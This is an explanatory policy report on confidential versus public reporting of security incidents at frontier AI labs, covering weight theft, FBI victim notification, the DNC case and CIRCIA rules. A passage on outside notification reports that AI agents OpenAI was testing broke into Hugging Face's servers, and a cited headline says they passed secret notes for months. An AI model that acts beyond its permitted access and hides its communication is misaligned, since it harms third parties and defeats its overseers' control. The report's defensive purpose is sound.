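# Confidential government reporting versus public disclosure of security incidents at frontier AI labs

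## What can be stolen from an AI lab and who might be told

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold files and knowledge that rivals, criminals and foreign governments want. When someone steals from a lab, its managers have to decide whom to tell. They can report the theft confidentially to a government body or trusted third party, under rules that protect the report from publication, or they can disclose the theft publicly. A confidential report can bring in investigators while the thief still believes that nobody has noticed, but people who don't receive it learn nothing. Public disclosure reaches everyone who might need to prepare, but the thief can read it too and may hide, speed up or destroy evidence.

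### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI

OpenAI neither reported a 2023 security breach to the government nor disclosed it publicly. Early that year, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times. The story also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the theft does not appear to have exposed training data, algorithms or customer data.

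In April 2023 executives told staff about the theft at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco, and they also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for a public statement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought that the theft did not endanger national security, since they took the hacker for a private individual and knew of no link to another state.

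Both reasons have weaknesses. The first is a sensible test for a leak of customer records but a poor guide to the importance of stolen designs. The second rested on the company's own judgement of who had carried out the attack. The FBI might have checked that judgement against other cases, but OpenAI did not ask it to. A private individual can also sell or pass on what they have taken.

Some employees were worried at the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was a leak of other information but its real motive was political. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. He alluded to the intrusion on a podcast, and the New York Times published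 the details on 4 July 2024 (Morris 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*), about 15 months after the staff meeting. An OpenAI spokesperson then disputed Aschenbrenner's description of the company's security, but acknowledged the incident and said the company had dealt with it and told the board.

In fairness to the executives, few people in the industry at the time thought a stolen model would be very dangerous. As late as June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the same newspaper that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society.

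### Model weights and research secrets

A trained AI model is largely a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

A report on securing model weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024) explains that a thief would want them because they condense the data, research and vast computing power that went into training. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

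A lab cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. While a model runs on the lab's own computers, staff can watch how customers use it, close accounts or withdraw the model, but they can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that the thief can also strip out the safety training the lab added before release. The thief can make more copies too, so even if the police seize one, nobody can be sure it was the last.

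Research secrets are the unpublished training methods, code and designs that would help a rival build a comparable model. They are harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so their exfiltration (copying them out of the lab's systems without permission) means moving a very large file, which the lab has some chance of noticing. A design is far smaller, and RAND observes that an engineer can memorize it and leave, and that many more people need to know it to do their jobs. Thiergart notes that a valuable secret may be a couple of lines of code, and that its loss could help an adversary sabotage the lab as well as catch up with it. After such a theft, a lab may never establish exactly what the thief learned, especially if the thief read conversations, as the 2023 hacker did.

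Some research secrets are now dangerous in themselves. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that leading labs had made unpublished discoveries that seriously threaten encryption. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. If one of them stole such a discovery, the first victims could be banks or ministries that have never dealt with the lab.

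Theft also differs from distillation, in which a company asks a rival's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, say AI companies based in China do this to American frontier models. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without anyone having to break in or take the weights.

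After a leak of customer data, the lab can usually work out whose records the intruder took and write to those people, who can then change a password or watch their bank accounts. After a theft of model weights, the lab cannot identify the people at risk this way, because they are whoever the thief decides to attack with the model. Most of them may not be customers, so telling customers would do little to protect them.

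### RAND's security levels

RAND's report also set out five security levels for labs. Each describes the most capable attacker that a lab at that level should be able to keep away from its weights.

| Security level | Attacker the lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading hacking organisations, such as state agencies |
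| 5 | Operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The scale rests mainly on expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. The team listed the ways an attacker might reach the weights, and the experts then estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. The list has 38 entries, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND treats its attacker categories as points on a continuum, so the difference between "at level 3" and "just below level 3" is a weak basis for conclusions.

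OpenAI and Anthropic are now at Rand's security level 3 (SL-3), according to security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper the ratings, and Faisal adds that Reuters could not independently verify the story. A lab at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, who worked for the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

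Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a reasonable complaint about the method, but Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 reaches a similar conclusion, and the company's own admission is better evidence than a leaked rating. In the report, Anthropic describes its security for its more capable models as not good enough. It says current safeguards cannot handle sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer has security strong enough to do so.

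Progress seems to have been slow. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. Part of the reason for the slow pace is that Rosen's remedies could delay the development of new models, as Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Labs would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs should "be required to do a lot more". Until they do, anyone planning how to respond to a theft should assume that a determined state could carry one out.

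### Thefts on the public record

As of early December 2026, no lab or government has publicly confirmed that an attacker broke into a frontier lab and took the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose weights the lab does not release.

Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that ranked among the best of its day: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks started with outsiders who had been given copies, researchers in Meta's case and early customers in Mistral's. Research secrets have a longer record of theft. Besides the OpenAI intrusion, Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

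Security researchers also got into both leading labs in the autumn of 2026. Three people from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). In October, Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026) reported that another group of testers had used flaws in other companies' software to enter Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service both labs use for much of their work. A hostile intruder there could have found much the same kind of material as the 2023 hacker did.

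The absence of a confirmed theft of weights is probably not very reassuring. Unlike friendly hackers, spies tend not to publish what they did. OpenAI's case stayed out of the press for more than a year, and might never have become public if employees had not disagreed about it. A lab at level 3 may also fail to notice the most skilled intruders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider "evidence dilemma" of this kind, in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so policymakers may act either too early, on poor information, or too late. Disclosure rules are a partial exception because they can produce some of the missing evidence.

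### Who might be told

Beyond its own staff and board, a lab that discovers a theft has several possible audiences:

- government agencies, which can investigate, compare the intrusion with others and draw on intelligence that the lab does not have;
- other frontier labs, which may have the same intruder in their systems and can search for the same traces, but which are also competitors;
- downstream defenders, meaning organisations outside the lab that would have to withstand misuse of a stolen model, such as banks, hospitals or the maintainers of widely used software;
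- customers, who will want to know whether the intruder touched their data or altered the service they rely on;
- the public, which includes investors, legislators and journalists, and also the thief.

These audiences need different information. An investigator wants the technical traces of the break-in. A hospital has little use for those, but would benefit from knowing what the stolen model can do and which of its systems to repair first. A lab can share this in a restricted warning, which is a private notice to a limited set of defenders who can act on it.

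The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of knowledge about risks among labs, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary, goes in all directions and happens whether or not there has been an incident. The Forum's members have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a particular event has occurred. It normally goes one way, from company to government, and the law often requires it by a deadline. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The lab's own technical, legal and security teams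 lead the response under time pressure, and they may call in outside experts or government agencies.

OpenAI presumably carried out some incident response in 2023, since it says it addressed the problem, but it did not report the incident to law enforcement. A company that treats responding and reporting as one task can easily believe it has dealt with an incident when it has only repaired its own systems.

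Based on this distinction, the Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report, and that early reports will be unreliable if a deadline assumes the company already knows the root cause. It adds that receiving reports does not give an authority the capacity to act on them. The Forum also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, arguing that broad ones would bury the serious cases. That argument has some force, but it comes from companies that would have to do the reporting. A narrow definition could easily have excluded the 2023 intrusion, in which the hacker took no weights or customer data.

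Two of the most important notices after a theft do not fit this scheme well. A restricted warning to downstream defenders is urgent and follows a specific event, so it is not information sharing in the Forum's sense, and it goes to organisations with no official authority, so it is not incident reporting. Public disclosure is not one of the three activities. Yet a lab whose weights have been stolen may have to consider both within days, alongside its report to the government and before it knows who the thief is.

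## How a lab learns of a theft, from its own logs or from an intelligence agency

A lab's staff may discover a theft in its logs, the records computers keep of logins, file transfers and other activity. An outside party, such as a supplier, a security researcher or even the thief, may tell the lab. Or a government may discover the theft through intelligence work and alert the lab.

If a lab's own staff discover a theft, its managers can still decide whether to tell the government. They don't have that choice when an intelligence agency discovers the theft first, because officials already know, and those officials may limit what the lab can tell others.

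### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates break-ins for its clients. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of its 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in the other 14%. Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom, unlike spies. Excluding the cases attackers disclosed, outsiders alerted the victim about 40% of the time.

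The median intruder spent 14 days in a network before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. The median was nine days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 25 when an outsider did. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs to get inside a company. A frontier lab should plan for intrusions to go unnoticed for about 122 days, since states and insiders are the attackers it is least able to stop.

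In that time an intruder could copy a model's weights so slowly that the lab might not notice. Sending a two-terabyte file evenly over 122 days would use only about 190 kilobytes a second, less than a typical high-definition video stream.

Mandiant also warns that keeping logs for 90 days, a common practice, is inadequate. In at least half of its espionage cases, a company with that policy would already have deleted the record of how the intruder got in. Intrusions using one spying tool, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. Spies install it on equipment such as routers, which has little storage and cannot run ordinary security software (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Some intruders also wipe the logs. A company that cannot establish what was taken may have to assume and disclose the worst case, so a lab with poor logs could announce that its weights were stolen when they were not.

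These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, at organisations that called in Mandiant. The true times are probably longer.

### News from outsiders

Sometimes a lab's secrets are on another company's computers, and the lab depends on that company to notice a theft. Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals then broke into a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. They used that access to reach Fireworks' own systems on 24 October, where they gained access to datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks notified the affected customers, including the software company Notion, which had to issue its own notice about the break-in at Fireworks.

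In another case the company responsible for a breach learned of it from the victim's public statement. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | OpenAI has a security incident on its own systems |
| 9 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
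| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible |

OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and only then connected it with the incident on its own systems. Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI the source, so this was not a theft from a frontier lab. It is still a good argument for public disclosure, whether or not state law required anyone to report the incident. If Hugging Face had told only the government, OpenAI would not have found out until an official guessed the connection. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FBI already knew.

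### The missing Chinese copy

Some people in the industry have taken the lack of a visible copy as evidence that nothing was stolen. In 2024 the founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, investigated security at the leading labs in coordination with the State Department. One insider told them that a security official at an unnamed lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China (Washington Times, 2024). The account is third-hand and may not be typical, but people outside the labs make the same inference.

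The absence of a recognisable public copy is weak evidence that no theft occurred. Let *r* be the chance that a thief would by now have let a recognisable copy appear in public. Let *q* be the chance that a similar model would have appeared without any theft. Seeing no such model multiplies the odds of a theft by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose the official started with a 20% suspicion of theft, and that *q* is zero. If one thief in ten would release a copy, the suspicion should fall only to about 18%. To lower it to 1%, the official would have to believe that 96% of thieves would publicly reveal what they had taken. That is hard to believe of an intelligence service, which could use a stolen model privately for hacking or research. A thief who took training methods would need time to build something with them, and the result might look like ordinary good work.

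*q* is also above zero, because distillation, which needs only a model's answers, can produce a lookalike without anyone stealing the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies had copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok this way. If *q* is as large as *r*, the presence or absence of a lookalike is no evidence of whether the weights were stolen. A lab has to look for signs of theft in its own systems or hear from someone who can see into the thief's systems.

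### How the US government notifies a victim

Victim notification is the term for a government telling an organisation that someone has hacked it, or is doing so now. A detailed public description of the American procedure is DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, which the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog, released in redacted form in April 2019. The auditors mainly examined notifications from November 2014 to December 2017, so the names of units and systems may have changed since. At that time it worked as follows:

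1. Officials find a lead. It may come from an FBI investigation, from a partner agency's intelligence or from a victim who reports an attack.
2. CyWatch, the FBI unit that coordinates responses to cyber incidents, rates the severity. It passes the lead to a Threat Manager, a headquarters supervisor responsible for a particular threat, who decides whether to notify the victim.
3. For a serious incident, such as one that threatens national security, the agencies involved hold a conference call to plan the first contact. They aim to do this within four hours of identifying the incident, or early on the next business day if it turns up out of hours and is not urgent. The FBI leads on the investigation and the Department of Homeland Security on protecting the victim's network.
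4. Agents try to get the intelligence into a form they can share. What they receive from other agencies is almost always classified Secret or higher, so they ask for a "tear-line", a passage that carries a lower classification than the rest of the document.
5. CyWatch sends the task to the FBI field office that covers the victim's area. An agent then visits, telephones or emails. Agents prefer to visit unless they already know the company.
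6. The company decides what to do. It has no duty to cooperate unless the FBI obtains a subpoena or other legal order.

A tear-line leaves out most of what makes the intelligence convincing. A secret report might describe how an agency got into a foreign server and found a lab's files there, while the lab might receive only the internet address of one of its own machines and a range of dates. That can still be enough for the lab to investigate. Agents told the auditors that a useful notification needs the affected addresses, the dates and some detail the victim can search for in its logs.

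With those details, a lab can look for the intruder, preserve the evidence and work out whether the affected machine could reach the weights. The FBI will often ask for copies of the logs and for permission to monitor the network while the intruder is still active. The monitoring may produce valuable intelligence, but it could also give the thief time to finish copying the weights.

The government may also know about a theft and not tell the lab. The Attorney General's guidelines let investigators withhold a notification that would interfere with an investigation. FBI policy favors notification more strongly, but accounts of it differ. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, obtained the procedures through a lawsuit, and its *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) quotes them as calling for notification "even when it may interfere" with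 another investigation or operation. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes the policy as requiring the FBI only to consider notification in such cases. Under either account, a lab can't assume it is safe because it hasn't heard from the FBI.

### What the auditors found

By December 2017 the FBI's tracking system, Cyber Guardian, listed 16,409 incidents and 20,803 notifications. The data were too poor for the auditors to work out how long victims typically waited for a call. At least 61 notifications were dated before the incident. The FBI had created a type of request for notifying victims so that the system would record the notifications, but 29 of the 31 field agents interviewed did not use it, and five had never heard of it. Homeland Security was not entering most of its notifications, and many from the most sensitive investigations were missing. Without a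 complete record, the FBI could not tell whether it had notified every victim. The investigation of a theft from a frontier lab could well be one of the sensitive ones.

The auditors also heard from 14 organisations that had received notifications. Seven said at least one notification had come too late or with too little detail to be useful. One company heard about an intrusion nine months after it happened and had trouble finding logs that old. In another case the FBI contacted the wrong person. Most of the 14 still thought highly of the agents they dealt with, and 13 said they volunteered information to their local field office. The sample was small and could not include organisations the FBI had failed to notify.

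Secrecy rules caused some of the delay. Agents had to wait for other agencies to lower the classification of information, and some notifications were held up to protect the identities of victims whom another agency had found. The government is unlikely to drop these rules because they protect intelligence sources and Americans' privacy. The auditors recommended that the FBI set standards for how quickly it notifies victims and the least it must tell them. The FBI and the Justice Department agreed with all 13 of the audit's recommendations, according to DOJ OIG (2019).

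SC Magazine reports that an Associated Press inquiry into Russian attempts to hack Americans' email identified about 500 targets and interviewed 80, of whom only two had received an FBI warning. An unnamed FBI source said the bureau had to prioritise because there were so many targets. A frontier lab would presumably rank higher than a private email account, and many of the 80 may have been targeted without being hacked.

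### The FBI's calls to the Democratic National Committee

The best-documented failure of victim notification involved the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. The DNC's IT director, Yared Tamene, described it under oath in August 2017 in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes*.

In September 2015 an FBI agent called the DNC's main switchboard and reached Tamene through the help desk. The agent asked him to look for a certain kind of web traffic but gave no dates, times or destination addresses. The agent called the suspected intruders "the Dukes", and Tamene did not realize that this was the Russian group some security companies called APT29 or Cozy Bear. He and his team searched their logs and found nothing.

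The agent kept in touch at least monthly, passing on information from other intelligence agencies that was already three weeks to a month old. In February 2016 they met, and the agent handed over a few strips of paper showing the times of suspicious traffic, but the FBI had blacked out the addresses. Tamene's team searched again without success. In April the FBI asked for email server logs, which the DNC took about ten days to gather and clear with its lawyers. On 28 April, the day before the DNC sent the logs, Tamene's team noticed an intruder opening users' password stores. The intruder turned out to be a second Russian group. The DNC then hired the security company CrowdStrike, which soon found the first group as well.

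Accounts of these months conflict. CNN's *2016 Presidential Campaign Hacking Fast Facts* reports that the FBI warned of Russian hackers in September, but Tamene thought the agent first mentioned Russians in November. The Washington Free Beacon's *DNC Ignored FBI Warnings Regarding Russian Cyber Attack*, a conservative outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes Tamene as a contractor who did little and wrote in a memo that he could not tell whether the call was a prank. Tamene testified that he followed up every call and told his supervisor each time. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but on either account the FBI spent months dealing with people who could not find the intruder.

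Congress put most of the blame on the FBI. CyberScoop's *Intel Committee blasts FBI for not notifying Russian hacking victims* reports that the House committee criticised the DNC for not taking the attack seriously enough, but said the FBI was responsible for taking the matter to more senior people. Senators from both parties also faulted the FBI, finding that it had no formal process for escalating a warning inside a victim organisation, according to CyberScoop's *Final Senate Intel report details remarkable contact between Trump campaign, Russian spies*.

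The warning did not spread well within the government either. Most of the administration officials interviewed for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* first learned of the break-in from the news media. They included Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser. The DNC had taken the story to the Washington Post, which published it on 14 June 2016, about nine months after the first call. A lab that has reported a theft to one agency in confidence, or learned of it from one, should not assume that the rest of the government knows.

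### Early warnings from CISA and the UK

CISA has a faster system for ransomware. Criminals often spend time inside a network before they lock or steal its data, and if someone tips off CISA during that time, it can warn the owner. The tips come from security researchers, internet infrastructure companies and intelligence agencies.

The scheme grew quickly. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) reports that more than 60 organisations were warned in the first months of 2023. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency sent over 1,200 warnings that year and over 2,100 in 2024. The total had reached 4,300 by August 2025, according to DeGrazia's *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, which summarises a livestream that month with the official in charge. CISA estimates that the warnings have prevented $9 billion in damage, but nobody can know how many of the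 attacks it warned about would have succeeded.

One employee, David Stern, sent all the notifications. He resigned in December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to move to another agency or leave. CISA said the programme was continuing, but people familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that many of the tips had depended on researchers' trust in Stern. This matters to labs because a researcher who comes across stolen weights also needs to know someone in government they trust enough to tell.

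The scheme works better against ransomware than it would against theft from a lab. Much of the harm in a ransomware attack comes at the end, when the criminals lock the victim's systems, so a warning a day earlier can prevent that harm. Once a thief has copied a lab's weights, a warning can only help the lab prepare for misuse.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free Early Warning service. Organisations that join register their internet addresses, domain names and a contact, so the centre knows in advance whom to alert. It alerts them when those addresses appear in its feeds of malicious activity, some of which are not public. A London lab such as Google DeepMind could use the service, but it only works if the intruder leaves traces in one of those feeds, which a careful state intruder may not do.

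The British government also plans to make large and medium-sized businesses report attacks, according to *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). These reports should give officials more leads to other victims, but companies can only report attacks they have noticed.

### What a lab needs before the call comes

Most of what went wrong at the DNC would have been cheap to prevent. A frontier lab should have at least the following in place:

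- A named security contact and a deputy, one of whom can answer at any hour. The local FBI field office and CISA should have their numbers, and the switchboard and help desk should know to put such calls through to them. The contact should confirm that a caller is genuine by ringing back on the field office's published number.
- A few people with security clearances, including an engineer who knows where the weights are and an executive who can order systems shut down. They can hear more than the tear-line and ask better questions, though classification rules will still limit what they can tell colleagues.
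- Logs that go back well over a year, in central storage that an intruder cannot easily wipe. They should cover routers and other network equipment as well as ordinary computers.
- A list of which machines have held weights or sensitive research, and when. If the FBI supplies only an address and a date, the lab can then tell within minutes how bad the news might be.
- A way to talk that does not use the company's own network. The FBI asked Tamene to investigate quietly, so he kept his findings out of DNC email. A lab that discusses an intrusion on Slack may be informing the intruder.
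- Advance legal advice on handing over logs and on whether to let the FBI monitor the network.
- A rule that the chief executive and the board hear about any credible government warning the same day, even if nobody has confirmed it.

The lab should also decide what to do if its search finds nothing. Tamene's team searched repeatedly for seven months without finding the first group of hackers, even though the FBI's warning was correct. After an unsuccessful search, the lab should treat the warning as unresolved, ask the agency for more detail, and bring in outside investigators with better tools.

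## Reporting to US cyber agencies under CIRCIA and information-sharing law

A lab that finds signs of a theft doesn't currently have to report it to CISA; only federal civilian agencies do. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, will require companies in important industries to report serious incidents to CISA, but only from dates set in a final rule that CISA hasn't issued yet. Until then, a lab can report voluntarily to CISA, the FBI or both. A 2026 White House directive deals separately with AI incidents.

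CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final one. The public meetings it held in June 2026 may indicate how the rule will change, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. The draft is not public. The White House has often cleared such drafts within a few weeks, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Wiley, a law firm, 2026), so the rule could appear at any time. Until then, the 2024 proposal is the best guide to what a lab would have to do, though many commenters asked CISA to narrow it.

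### Which companies would have to report

Under the U.S. Code, a "covered entity" is a company that belongs to a critical infrastructure sector and meets a test that CISA sets in the final rule. A presidential directive lists 16 such sectors, including energy, health care and information technology.

Under the proposed test, a company in any of these sectors would have to report if it was too large to count as a small business. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* explains that the government measures size by staff or annual revenue, depending on the industry. Frontier labs are far above any such limit, so they would have to report under this test if they belong to one of the sectors.

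AI is not its own critical infrastructure sector. A lab that sells access to its models over the internet looks like an information technology company, and CISA reads the sectors broadly. King & Spalding note that the organisations CISA thought might fall outside them included law firms, advertising firms and think tanks. OpenAI or Anthropic would have trouble arguing that it belongs in that group. A lab that did only research and sold nothing would have a better case for being outside the sectors.

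Some doubt remains even for the large labs. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to declare key AI models and companies critical infrastructure and to put CISA in charge of cyber threats to them, CyberScoop reports. The group's proposed AI sector would include frontier labs and their model weights, so such a declaration would remove the doubt.

The final rule could also cover only part of a lab. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, objected that the proposal would cover companies that are not critical infrastructure. According to Fisher Phillips' *Silicon Valley Snapshot on Looming Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, the group asked CISA to cover only a company's critical infrastructure offerings. If CISA agreed, a lab might have to report an attack on the service its customers use but not the theft of an unreleased model from its research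 machines.

That would be a poor result, and CISA has good reason to avoid it. Congress told the agency to consider how much a break-in could harm national security, how likely foreign governments are to target the company, and whether the intruder could gain something that helps disrupt infrastructure, such as information about security flaws or tools for testing defences. A model that is good at finding software flaws could provide both.

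### Whether a quiet theft of weights would count

Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights without disrupting the lab's services. Under CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the lab would have to report this only if it was a "substantial cyber incident", meaning that it had at least one of four listed effects. An attempt that the lab blocked would not qualify, because the incident must actually have jeopardized information or systems.

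| Effect in the proposed rule | Does a quiet theft of weights qualify? |
|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or network | Very probably, through loss of confidentiality |
| Serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operational systems | Probably not |
| Disruption of business, or of the delivery of goods or services | No |
| Unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, other hosting company or supply chain | Yes, if the thief got in that way |

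The case for the first effect is strong. CISA wrote that a "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically count, as would an outsider's persistent access to a company's systems. Even brief access to certain high-value systems could be enough. Copying terabytes of a lab's most valuable data seems well within this description, even if no customer notices.

Research secrets are a harder case. CISA would look at the type and volume of the data, the impact of the loss and how long it lasted. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took little data, but it was sensitive, and long access to the forum might have been enough by itself to make the breach reportable. An engineer who downloads design files without permission probably causes a cyber incident, but one who memorises a design and joins a rival probably does not, since nothing has happened to a computer system.

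The fourth effect has a lower threshold because the access does not have to be substantial. A covered lab would have to report an intruder who came in through its cloud provider and saw any nonpublic information. The October 2026 break-in at Fireworks, which began at a company hosting its research machines, would qualify if Fireworks were a covered entity.

CISA cannot set the threshold for a reportable incident below the minimum Congress set, but it can set it higher. If the final rule focused on incidents that interrupt services, labs might not have to report a theft of model weights that caused no disruption. Anyone reading the final rule for a lab should first check whether it covers such thefts.

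### The 72-hour and 24-hour clocks

Under the U.S. Code, a covered company will have 72 hours to report from when it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, and CISA cannot demand a report sooner. The first alert does not start the 72 hours. If an engineer notices an odd transfer on Monday and the security team concludes at noon on Wednesday that someone has probably taken the model weights, the report is due at noon on Saturday.

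Congress did not define "reasonable belief", and for a theft this may matter more than the number of hours allowed for reporting. A vague warning like the FBI's first call to the DNC probably would not start the reporting period, since the IT staff searched and found nothing, but a call naming a machine that the lab knows held its weights might. A lab could also delay the deadline by investigating slowly, so it should record when it reached its conclusion and on what evidence, in case CISA asks.

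CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline will not guarantee that the government learns of a theft early. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for 122 days, and the 72 hours would come on top of that.

A covered company must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack itself was too minor to report. The proposed definition of a ransomware attack includes compromising the confidentiality of data to extort money, so a lab that paid a hacker not to publish its weights would probably have to report the payment within 24 hours. If it paid before the 72-hour deadline for reporting the theft, it could cover both the theft and the payment in one report.

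A report on a theft must describe the affected systems, the likely dates, the flaws the intruder used, the defences in place, the kinds of information taken and any suspects. The lab has to supply these details only where they are applicable and available, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause. A law firm or security company can file the report, but the lab remains responsible for meeting the requirement.

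The lab must then promptly send CISA a supplement whenever it has substantial new or different information. This duty lasts until the lab tells CISA that the incident is over and "fully mitigated and resolved". Since a lab cannot recall stolen weights, it isn't clear when, if ever, it could truthfully say this about a weight theft. The lab must also preserve relevant data for a period that the final rule will set.

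### What happens if a lab does not report

If CISA learns of an unreported theft from a newspaper or another part of the government, its Director can ask the company for information under the U.S. Code. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the Director can issue a subpoena. The Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish a refusal as contempt.

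These provisions set no fine for missing the original deadline, and the main penalty for staying silent is a loss of protection. An answer to CISA's first request gets the same protection as a report made on time. But if the lab waits for a subpoena, CISA's Director may pass its answer to federal regulators or prosecutors, who can use it against the lab. The Act also allows penalties under government purchasing rules, including suspension from federal contracts, which could hurt a lab with large government customers.

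### How the law protects a report

CIRCIA gives companies a partial safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that reporting an incident will not be used against the reporter, within set limits. The U.S. Code contains these protections:

- **Public records.** Nobody can obtain the report through a request under the Freedom of Information Act or similar state and local laws.
- **Privilege and trade secrets.** Sending the report to CISA does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
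- **Regulators.** Federal, state and local governments cannot use information obtained solely through the report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. There is an exception if a regulator expressly accepts reports to CISA in place of its own.
- **Evidence.** Opponents in a lawsuit cannot obtain the report or use it in court. The same goes for drafts and other documents that the company created solely to prepare it.
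- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can sue the company merely for having submitted a report that the Act requires.

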